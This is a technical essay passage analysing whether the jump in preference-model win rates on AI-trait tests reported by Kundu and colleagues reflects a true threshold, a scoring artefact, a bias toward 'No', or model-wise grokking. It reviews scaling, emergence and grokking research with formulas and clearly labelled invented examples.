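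If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the removable loss falls as a smooth power law. With α = 1, doubling the model's size halves this loss. Learning the 1,000th quantum removes only about a thousandth of what is left, which would be too small to see on a graph of average loss. But on a test that depends entirely on that quantum, the model would go from failure to success. Average loss can therefore fall smoothly even if individual skills appear abruptly.

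Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on toy datasets. For language models, they tentatively found that the frequencies of the skills they identified roughly follow the power law the theory requires. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory can accurately predict how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. The theory seems to be more a useful simplification than a full account of how networks learn.

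Applied to the traits, the quantization model would suggest that only large models learn to notice a desire for more options during pre-training, because ordinary text rarely requires this skill. But the order in which models learn skills depends on the data. If more of the text required this skill, models should learn it earlier, and a smaller model could then learn it. Even if the quantization model is right, the task may not require 175 billion parameters.

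Six of the nine trait sets lagged at 52 billion parameters and then improved in the same interval, which is also a little surprising. One missing skill that all six needed would explain this more easily than six separate skills. That skill is unlikely to be answering yes-or-no questions, since the 52-billion-parameter model handled that format on risk-seeking and desire for power.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

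Whether the 2023 jump shows a threshold depends on what "threshold" means. In the strictest sense, a threshold is a discontinuity in the score at one particular model size. Training more models around that size would locate the jump more precisely but would not smooth it out. Induction heads plausibly have such a threshold between one layer and two.

The survey describes a case that may be closer to what happens in large models. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. Models below a critical size learned almost nothing from the biographies, and the transition also appeared in validation loss. Gu and colleagues argue that training devotes a model's limited capacity to whatever reduces the loss most, so the biographies become worth learning only when there is enough capacity. This threshold is real, but the critical size depends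 on how often the facts appear.

"Threshold" can also describe a steep but smooth rise, like the one in the table of sub-skills. In that case, additional models between 52 and 175 billion parameters would fall along the curve. The largest model would still be far better than the next one down, but its advantage would not require a new mechanism, and someone who had measured the sub-skills could have predicted the rise.

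In everyday use, a threshold is often the level below which performance is useless, and that level depends on the purpose. In the invented example, the win rate reaches 60% at about 37 billion parameters and 80% at about 119 billion, so developers who need different win rates would report different thresholds from the same curve. This kind of threshold matters in practice because a preference model that often scores the risky answer higher is a poor reward for training an assistant.

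Kundu and colleagues use more than one of these meanings. Their term "phase transition" suggests a discontinuity, but in their comparison with moral self-correction they say only that learning from the good-for-humanity principles works "adequately only at 175B", which is a claim about usefulness.

Their results support that practical claim fairly well for the training recipe they used. The results also suggest a steep rise on most of the trait sets, but the two largest sizes are too far apart to show a discontinuity. Evidence of a new mechanism would have to come from inside the networks, for example a component that only the largest model has and evidence that removing it makes the model's win rate collapse.

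## The view that the measure creates the jump

A score can jump even if the model improves steadily. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that this accounts for most reported emergent abilities. The paper does not study preference models, and its best-known derivation doesn't fit a win rate over two answers, but a related effect could produce a similar curve.

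### How exact-match scoring bends a smooth curve

The derivation starts from the steady fall in a language model's loss as the model grows. Let N be the number of parameters, and suppose that the loss per token follows a power law, where c is a positive constant and α is negative:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the right token, so p equals e raised to the power −ℓ(N). Now suppose that a task counts as solved only if all L tokens of the answer are right, as in a sum with an L-digit result. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

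$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}.$$

The following invented example has five-token answers. Each model is larger than the one before by whatever factor halves the loss.

| Loss per token | Each token right | All five right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

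Between the first two models, the chance of getting a token right more than doubles, but accuracy stays close to zero. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. On a test of 1,000 questions, the first model would get 0.3 answers right on average, so it would usually score exactly zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation has three parts. The first is the choice of measure, and the second is the size of the test set. The third is that researchers usually test few large models, which leaves wide gaps in the part of the curve where the rise occurs. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that token errors aren't independent, but treating them as independent gives curves that look like the published ones.

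### Tests on language and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3 and its instruction-trained versions. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models grew. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the changes, insertions and deletions needed to reach the right answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

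This is good evidence that the smaller models had a partial ability that accuracy scores didn't show. It is weaker evidence that nothing abrupt happened, because OpenAI offered the family at only four sizes. The largest had 175 billion parameters and the next largest 6.7 billion, so the ability could have changed suddenly somewhere in that 26-fold gap even though the four points fit a smooth line.

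They then computed an emergence score for each combination of task, measure and model family in BIG-Bench. The score is large when the total change across model sizes is much larger than the typical change between neighbouring sizes. At most 5 of the 39 measures they examined showed possible emergence. In a separate, hand-labelled list of claimed emergent abilities, two measures accounted for more than 92% of the claims. One requires the output to match the target exactly. The other, multiple choice grade, gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

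BIG-Bench often applies several measures to one task, which makes that share more meaningful than if most tasks were scored only in these two ways. The researchers also found tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade had jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

Some reported jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 measures per task and results from about 10 model families, so someone looking for jumps has tens of thousands of curves to search. This is less of a concern for the trait preference models, because Kundu and colleagues report one measure on nine related test sets, and the jump appears in the average of all nine.

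In another test, the researchers created jumps in image models, where nobody seemed to have reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, with some cutoffs the larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire an ability to rebuild images. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single images but appeared to jump when success required a whole sequence of correct answers. A third experiment, with another kind of network and handwritten digits, gave the same result, especially when the plot included only a few network sizes.

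A steep curve is therefore poor evidence by itself of a sudden change in the model. But these experiments show only that a measure can create a jump, and a particular jump in a language model could still have another cause. The paper states that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists objected that the work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

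### Why the formula does not fit the trait tests

Most trait tests have one-word answers, so a model doesn't have to get several tokens right at once. L is effectively 1, and the formula no longer bends the curve. Chance is also 50% rather than nearly zero. The fourth power in the example of four sub-skills came from an assumption about what happens inside the model, whereas the power in the arithmetic tests comes from the scoring.

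A win rate is sharp in a different way, because each item switches from failure to success when its margin crosses zero, much as under multiple choice grade. If the margins of all 1,000 items in a set crossed zero at the same model size, the win rate would jump from 0 to 100%. Normally they cross at different sizes, because some statements are much easier than others.

Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean s and standard deviation 1. The win rate is then Φ(s), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below s. At s = 0 the model wins half the time, no better than chance. It wins 60% of the time at s = 0.25, 69% at 0.5, and 84% at 1. The win rate rises fastest at s = 0, where the model is just beginning to detect the trait.

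So reducing margins to wins and losses does not produce a long flat stretch near 50%. If anything, it makes early progress easier to see. It can hide that progress only if something else keeps many margins away from zero.

### A preference model that likes the word "No"

One possible explanation is a fixed bias toward one of the two answers, such as scoring "No" above "Yes" whatever the statement says. A preference model with this bias would get almost every item right where "No" is harmless and almost every item wrong where "Yes" is harmless, and these results would nearly cancel out.

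The following illustration is invented and uses no data from the 2023 experiments. Let s be the model's sensitivity to the trait and b its liking for "No". Half of the items have "No" as the harmless answer, and their average margin is s + b. The other half have "Yes" as the harmless answer, and their average margin is s − b. Individual margins vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, so the win rate W is

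$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(s+b) + \Phi(s-b)\right].$$

The average margin over all items is s, because b cancels. In the table, b is 2 and sensitivity doubles from each model to the next.

| Sensitivity s | Wins where "No" is harmless | Wins where "Yes" is harmless | Overall win rate | Win rate if b were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% | 4% | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 7% | 53% | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 16% | 58% | 84% |
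| 2 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The first three models look nearly useless, though the third is four times as sensitive as the first. Sensitivity shows up in the overall win rate only once it is large enough relative to the bias toward "No". An equally strong bias toward "Yes" would give the same overall figures.

With 1,000 items, the first model would be hard to tell from one that guesses, because its expected win rate is 1.4 points above chance, which is less than one standard error. The difference would reach two standard errors only with more than 5,000 items.

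The illustration also assumes that sensitivity doubles from each model size to the next. If it instead rose in equal steps from 0.8 to 4, the win rates would be 56, 67, 83, 94 and 99%, with no sudden jump. A bias toward "No" can hide early progress, but the late rise also requires either accelerating growth in sensitivity or a wide gap between the last two model sizes.

There is a hint that something in the real set-up favoured "No". The chat models that Kundu and colleagues trained against good-for-humanity preference models answered "No" on nearly all the test sets of this kind, including ones about politics and religion. The researchers attribute this to neutrality, since the models' full-length answers declined to express an opinion. But this evidence comes from what the chat models wrote after training against the largest preference models, so it doesn't show how the smaller preference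 models scored a bare "Yes" or "No".

The desire for survival set, the easiest one, also fits this idea, because its answers are longer and a bias toward one word should matter less in longer answers. But the sets on risk-seeking and desire for power evidently used the usual Yes-or-No format, and the 52-billion-parameter model did reasonably well on both. An equally strong bias toward "No" on all eight sets can't explain this unless the model was also much more sensitive to those two traits.

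The smaller good-for-humanity models did rather well on ordinary harmlessness comparisons, even though those are also scored as a right or wrong choice between two responses. This fits the calculation with b at 0 and suggests that the cause may lie in the format or difficulty of the trait items.

### The balance of "Yes" and "No"

The illustration assumes that each answer is harmless on half the items. Kundu and colleagues do not give the proportion for any of the nine sets. Chat models that always said "No" scored about 50%, which suggests that the collection as a whole is close to balanced, though individual sets could still be unbalanced.

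An imbalance in how often "No" is the harmless answer would change the weakest model's win rate a good deal. That model has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a bias toward "No" of 2 in the table. If "No" were harmless on 70% of the items, the model would have a win rate of about 70% and seem to have learned something. If "No" were harmless on only 30%, its win rate would be about 32%, well below chance. The strongest model would score around 98 or 99% either way.

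Different proportions across the nine sets could therefore make a small preference model look competent on some traits and poor on others, even if it detected them all equally well. The gaps would close as sensitivity grew. Kundu and colleagues found roughly this, with three sets ahead of the other six at 52 billion parameters. They attribute the better results to simpler traits. That may well be right, but nobody can tell the two explanations apart without knowing the proportions.

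Checking this would take very little work, since other researchers have used the same collection. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which tests a way of shifting a model's behaviour through its internal activity, describes the collection as having more than 100 categories with 1,000 generated items each. Kundu and colleagues also took 1,000 items from most sets, so they probably used whole sets, including any imbalance in them.

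With the original scores, researchers could run a better check by reporting two win rates per set, one for each harmless answer. A strong bias toward "No" would then be obvious, as in the first row, where the rates are 99% and 4%. They could also pair each statement with its opposite, so that the harmless answer switches, and add the two margins. The bias cancels in the sum, (s + b) + (s − b) = 2s. If a pair counted as a win when this sum was positive, the weakest model in the illustration would win about 64% of pairs, and the third model about 92%.

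Publishing the average margin would help, but it could also mislead. If a larger preference model is simply more confident, so that every margin is twice as big, its average margin doubles but it ranks the same items correctly. The average needs to be compared with the spread of the margins, which the illustration holds fixed at 1.

### The gap between 52 and 175 billion parameters

Using the real model sizes in the illustration shows how much the 3.4-fold gap between the two largest preference models could matter. Suppose sensitivity rises from 0.25 at 6.4 billion parameters to 4 at 175 billion, multiplying by about 1.8 with each doubling of size. With a bias toward "No" of 2, the five win rates are 51, 53, 55, 64 and 99%.

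That jump, 35 points in the last step, is much sharper than the one in the table. But a model with 95 billion parameters, halfway across the gap on a logarithmic scale, would have a win rate of 83%. With that model added, the curve would rise by 19 points and then 16, and would look steep rather than sudden.

Up to 52 billion parameters, this invented curve matches the one from the example of four sub-skills to the nearest percentage point, even though it comes from a liking for a word rather than from skills that have to combine. Five win rates would not be enough to tell the two causes apart. The real data are even harder to interpret because scores may vary between training runs.

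### Tipping points in pre-training loss

If right-or-wrong scoring creates the jumps, they should vanish under continuous measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* and found that some remained. They also plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average loss on the text that a model learns from, instead of parameter count, because a small model that trains for long enough can reach the same loss as a larger one.

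The researchers trained more than 30 language models from scratch, using the same basic architecture and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each main model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 sets of questions. They also trained 28 other models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on different amounts of text.

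When performance was plotted against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of the tests, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of maths word problems in English and Chinese), models performed no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved.

The format of the questions doesn't seem to explain the difference. Like MMLU, the reading test RACE uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples, but scores on it rose smoothly. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters more, since RACE supplies the passage containing the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge of many subjects.

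They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first was the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which also began to improve only at the tipping point. The second was the Brier score that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. For N questions with C options each, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2,$$

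where ŷ is the probability that the model gives to option j of question i, and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. This score did improve before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement was not progress on the task.

Their example is two models that ignore the question. One always puts 100% on option A, which gives a Brier score of 1.5 if each of four options is correct equally often. The other puts 25% on each option and scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks twice as good even though neither links questions to answers. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can do that, and the models tested didn't score that low until their loss fell past the tipping point.

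Du and colleagues make the same criticism of the LaMDA result. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown smooth Brier scores on four BIG-Bench tasks, with two, two, four and five options. Du and colleagues think these scores were averages over the options, because one score would otherwise be implausibly low. If so, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. Most of the scores on the smooth line may therefore have been no better than guessing.

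Some of the original critics later described a related difficulty. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out that a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong options as well as that of the right one. Predicting the score therefore means predicting how all these probabilities change with scale. A preference model presents a simpler version of the same problem, with only two scores to predict.

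### How far the reply succeeds

The results on MMLU and C-Eval are strong evidence against the claim that emergence always disappears under a continuous measure. Performance still began to improve late under such a measure, but it then climbed gradually as loss fell. Schaeffer and colleagues had disputed both that abilities appear without warning and that they appear almost instantly. The tipping points are better evidence against the first objection than against the second.

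The tipping points also don't show that an ability requires a large model. All three of the main models started to improve at a loss of about 2.2, although the largest had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher pre-training loss and present at lower loss. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on model size, so a threshold in loss corresponds to a threshold in parameters. A smaller model can cross the same loss threshold if it trains on more text. If the trait jump had a similar cause, the 52-billion-parameter model might have needed longer pre-training rather than more parameters.

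The probability of the correct answer is also not an entirely neutral measure. In the illustration, a margin m corresponds to a probability of sigmoid(m) for the harmless answer. Leaving out the random variation, the average probability across the two halves of the test is 53, 55, 61, 74 and 94% as sensitivity doubles at each step. This curve bends nearly as much as the win rate's, even though probability is a continuous measure. A bias towards one option letter could delay the apparent start of improvement on MMLU in the same way. Du and colleagues consider a model that always chooses A, but only as an example of a misleading Brier score. They don't report how strongly their own small models favoured particular letters.

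A smooth measure can also hide an abrupt change. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They report that it switched from fragments to coherent words at a distinct point in training, with no visible change in the loss. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one tiny model and measures chosen for the purpose, but it is a reason not to treat a smooth loss curve as proof that everything about a model changed smoothly.

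The reply applies only loosely to preference models. Du and colleagues tested language models by prompting them, without the fine-tuning that preference models go through. They cite earlier work in which models with the same pre-training loss performed differently after fine-tuning. Kundu and colleagues do not report the pre-training losses of their five models, so nobody can plot the trait results against loss in the same way. Even with those losses, the graph would need a version of the win rate that a bias toward "No" could not distort.

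## The view that the jump is grokking along model size

Kundu and colleagues called the jump "grok-like". Taken literally, this implies that the smaller preference models memorised their training comparisons and that only the largest one found the rule behind them. Whether that is plausible depends on why networks grok, which researchers understand fairly well for modular arithmetic and much less well for anything else.

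### How a small network learns to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. They trained it with strong weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network fitted the training pairs quickly, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

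The trained network adds numbers by turning them into rotations. On a clock, 5 hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, and the hand gets there without a separate step for wrapping round. The network does much the same on a circle with 113 positions. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far each step turns the hand. It then combines the two inputs using standard trigonometric identities:

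$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Finally, it scores each candidate answer c with terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, because the angle w(a + b − c) is then a whole number of turns.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. This network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 make 112, which is nearly a full turn. For the other four values of k, that wrong answer gets −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five counted equally, it would score about 1.4 in total, and the right answer would score 5.

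Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

### Progress before accuracy rises

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they defined two measures to look for it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed from the output. A network that has memorised the pairs hardly depends on the frequencies, so its excluded loss is low. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on them.

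| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

A circuit here is a set of network components that together carry out a computation. For about 8,000 epochs the network was building the circuit for addition while its training and test losses hardly moved. The sudden improvement came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit on unseen pairs. So even in the best-understood case of grokking, the jump in accuracy does not mark when the network acquires the ability.

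This is encouraging for anyone who suspects that the 52-billion-parameter preference model had made hidden progress. But the two measures work only for this task, and finding them took a lot of manual analysis. Nanda and colleagues also have no general way to predict when the transition will happen. An equivalent study of preference models would have to find the components that detect a desire for power in the largest model, then look for weaker versions of them in the next smaller model.

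### Why the general rule displaces memorised answers

The three phases leave open why training should replace one solution with another when both fit the training data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general solution is cheaper. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

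where L_data is the loss on the training examples, ‖θ‖ is the norm of the parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares), and α sets the strength of the weight decay. Even after every training answer is right, the network can lower L_data by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. The second term penalises larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with a small parameter norm, so shifting weight to a more efficient circuit lowers the total.

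Memorising needs larger weights with every additional example, while a rule that already covers new examples needs the same weights however many there are. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising needs 1 unit of weight size per example and the rule needs 2,000 units. With 1,000 examples, memorising needs less than the rule, so training favours memorising. With 4,000, the rule needs half as much as memorising. Varma and colleagues call the number of examples at which the two are equal the critical dataset size.

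Grokking's delay requires the general circuit to be both more efficient than the memorising circuit and slower to learn. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues got grokking when both conditions held. When they made the two circuits equally fast to learn, test loss fell along with training loss. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell.

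They then tested the theory on real networks, mostly on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which follow no rule. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but networks that had learned addition did not. The theory also implies that grokking can be reversed, and the experiment that tested this is probably the best evidence for the theory. The researchers trained a network on the full addition table until it was perfect, then continued training it on only a small part of the table. If that part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. How small the part had to be did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory had predicted.

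Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six ended in such a state, which they call semi-grokking. In one of them, test accuracy settled at 83%. Semi-grokking is rare even when researchers look for it, partly because the critical size varies with the random seed.

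Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, because grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker effect. They also expect realistic tasks to look different. Modular addition has an efficient general solution and an inefficient memorised one, with nothing in between, so the switch is sharp. A language model has many circuits that differ in efficiency and learning speed. A preference model could, for example, learn to mark down the words "power" and "control", which is neither memorisation nor real recognition of the trait. With enough partial rules like that, improvement would probably be gradual instead of sudden.

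### A rival account based on the size of the weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay without comparing the costs of two circuits. They argue that networks generalise best when the norm of their weights is close to a certain value, w_c. Above it, many settings of the weights fit the training data and generalise badly. A network that starts with a larger norm, w_0, quickly settles on one of these. Weight decay of strength γ then shrinks the norm roughly as w_0e^{−γt}, so it takes about

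$$t = \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

to arrive where generalisation is good. Halving the weight decay should double the wait, and in a small test network the time to generalise did scale this way, while the time to fit the training data did not change.

Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking outside arithmetic. For handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and started with unusually large weights. For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and initial weights six times the normal size. The network fitted the training set within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000. The effect was generally weaker than in arithmetic, and it disappeared with normal starting weights and the full datasets. They also almost eliminated grokking in arithmetic by keeping the norm of the weights small throughout training.

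The theory may tie grokking too closely to one geometry. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced grokking in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models but not neural networks, and in one case they saw no clear example of the spherical zone that *Omnigrok* describes. They suggest a looser version of the theory, in which training finds complicated solutions easily and reaches simple ones slowly. However, in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) claim that a similar formula holds across 293 runs on small tasks. Their method predicts the delay with an average error of about 35%.

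Varma and colleagues think *Omnigrok* is compatible with their own account, because oversized weights are one cause of slow generalisation. But *Omnigrok* gives little reason to expect grokking in preference models. These models start training from the weights of a pre-trained language model instead of large random ones, and the 98,777 comparisons are not obviously a small dataset for a model already trained on language.

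### From training time to model size

All of this concerns a single network as it trains. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* extends the idea to model size. Double descent is a pattern in which test performance improves, worsens as the model begins to fit its training data closely, and then improves again. The paper represents learning as a set of patterns. At time t, pattern i handles a training example correctly with probability

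$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(t-b_i)}},$$

where γ_i is the highest probability it reaches, α_i is how quickly it develops and b_i is when it develops fastest. In grokking, a pattern that fits only the training data develops early and one that generalises develops late. The paper's further claim is that model size can take the place of t. A small model would then resemble a large one at an early stage of training.

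To test this, the researchers trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each. Training accuracy became high at smaller widths than test accuracy did, which is model-wise grokking. As width increased, test loss fell, rose around the sizes where the models began to fit the whole training set, then fell again. This is decent evidence that the pattern can occur, but it comes from one task and doesn't show that size and training time are interchangeable in general.

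In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues combined this with the idea of a critical dataset size. They trained networks of many sizes on addition modulo 113 and found that larger networks needed fewer examples to generalise. A network of width 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. They also trained networks on random labels and found that larger ones could memorise more.

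These two trends produce different behaviour at different sizes. A very small network can't memorise all its training data, so it memorises some of it and may then learn part of the rule, which reduces its remaining errors. A somewhat larger network can memorise everything and never generalises, because it has too few examples to make the rule worthwhile. An even larger network memorises first and then groks.

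With 2,600 training examples, test accuracy rose at first as networks grew, fell to zero between widths of about 24 and 40, and then began to recover. Testing only widths from 24 upwards would have shown a flat line followed by a rise, much like the curves for the preference models. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy improved steadily with size, and the model-wise grokking disappeared. So if the 2023 jump had this cause, it should depend heavily on the number of comparisons.

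Huang and colleagues also produced something closer to an emergent ability. They mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples whose answers were random, so the network could only memorise them. Test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times as large as one that could learn addition alone. They attribute this to the random answers occupying the network's capacity, so that the general rule develops only when there is plenty of spare capacity. When they gave the two tasks separate parameters, the ability appeared in smaller networks.

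Doubling the number of random examples had little effect on the model size at which addition appeared, which fits this explanation poorly because the extra examples should have used up more capacity. Huang and colleagues also reported the best of three runs for each setting. They studied only arithmetic, but they suggest that pre-training may work similarly, since a language model has to store many facts while learning general skills.

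### When memorising becomes faster than generalising

Song and Ye looked more closely at the size at which networks begin to grok. They measured two times for each size. The generalisation time is the number of epochs until the network gets 99% of unseen division problems right. The memorisation time is the number of epochs until it fits 99% of a set of random labels containing as much information as the division problems. They hypothesised that a network groks if its memorisation time is shorter than its generalisation time.

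Grokking did not begin as soon as networks were large enough to memorise the data. For p = 113, where p is the prime that sets the size of the table, half of the division table has 6,328 equations, and memorising their answers takes about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so around 55,000 parameters should be enough. Yet networks with more capacity than this still generalised with no delay instead of memorising first.

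As networks grew, both times fell, but the memorisation time at first fell much faster. Song and Ye fitted these laws:

$$T_{\text{gen}} = A\,p^{-0.452}\,P^{-1.11}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = B\,e^{15.5 f}.$$

Here P is the number of parameters, f is the share of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill, and A and B are constants of about 802 million and 2.94. For p = 113, the laws give roughly these times:

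| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 210 | 120 |
| 300,000 | 51 | 79 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 |

Networks with fewer than about 240,000 parameters learn division before they could have memorised the answers, while larger ones memorise the answers first and generalise later.

Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the measured crossing point ranked the primes almost exactly by the network size they needed for consistent grokking, with a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match. But it consistently overestimated the size itself, and consistent grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller. The offset also changed with the training settings, so researchers would have to recalibrate the method for each new set-up.

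Some of the offset may come from how Song and Ye measured memorisation. They scored training accuracy with dropout on, a setting that disables random parts of the network during training. Scoring the same networks with dropout off made memorisation appear 2 to 14 times faster, which would move the crossing point to smaller networks.

The fitted laws also imply that the two times cross again at a much larger size, because memorisation time levels off while generalisation time keeps falling. Grokking should therefore occur only within a range of sizes, and this range should narrow as p increases. Song and Ye predicted that the range would vanish when p reached about 168, but they still found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191. They found none at 193, 197 or 199.

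"Consistent" here means that all ten seeds showed some delay, even if it lasted only one epoch. At the prime 199, 30 of the 190 runs still generalised late, so grokking became less reliable at large primes but did not disappear. Many of the delays near the onset lasted only a few epochs, far shorter than those in the curves of Power and colleagues.

The order of events matters most for the 2023 jump. Song and Ye found delays only in their larger networks. The preference models show roughly the reverse, performing weakly at smaller sizes and well at the largest.

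These findings need not contradict each other, because the pattern along model size also depends on when training stops. If all the networks in the table stopped after 60 epochs, the one with 200,000 parameters would have neither memorised nor generalised, the one with 300,000 would only have memorised, and the one with a million would have done both. Test accuracy would jump between 300,000 and a million parameters, which would count as model-wise grokking. After 200 epochs, all four would have generalised and the jump would be gone. These predictions rely on fitted laws that are only approximate, but they show how stopping every network after the same number of epochs can make a difference in learning speed look like a difference in ability.

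Weight decay could matter in the same way. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* used a weight decay of 0.00001, compared with 1 in Song and Ye's main experiments. If weak weight decay slowed generalisation, some of the narrower networks might have generalised after 400,000 steps.

### What model-wise grokking predicts for preference models

If the 2023 jump were model-wise grokking, the smaller preference models would match the feedback model's labels well on the comparisons they trained on and do badly on new ones. Kundu and colleagues report neither figure. The nine trait sets can't replace a test on new comparisons, because they differ from the training data in format and sometimes in topic. Three measurements on the 52-billion-parameter model would help to separate the possibilities:

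| Training comparisons | New comparisons of the same kind | Trait tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | Poor | It memorised the comparisons, as model-wise grokking requires |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | It did not learn the comparisons |
| Good | Good | Poor | It learned the comparisons but could not apply them to the tests |

"Good" training accuracy would have to be judged relative to what the labels allow. The feedback model's labels are probabilities, some close to 50%, so even an excellent preference model would not reach the near-perfect accuracy that models reach on modular arithmetic.

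Some published results make the first row look unlikely. The 52-billion-parameter trait model did reasonably well on three of the nine test sets, none of which it had trained on. The smaller good-for-humanity models also recognised harmful replies from other datasets rather well. A model that had only memorised its comparisons should have scored close to chance on all of these. The grokking account allows for partial generalisation, as in semi-grokking, but a model that succeeds on some traits and fails on others looks more like one that has learned several partial rules.

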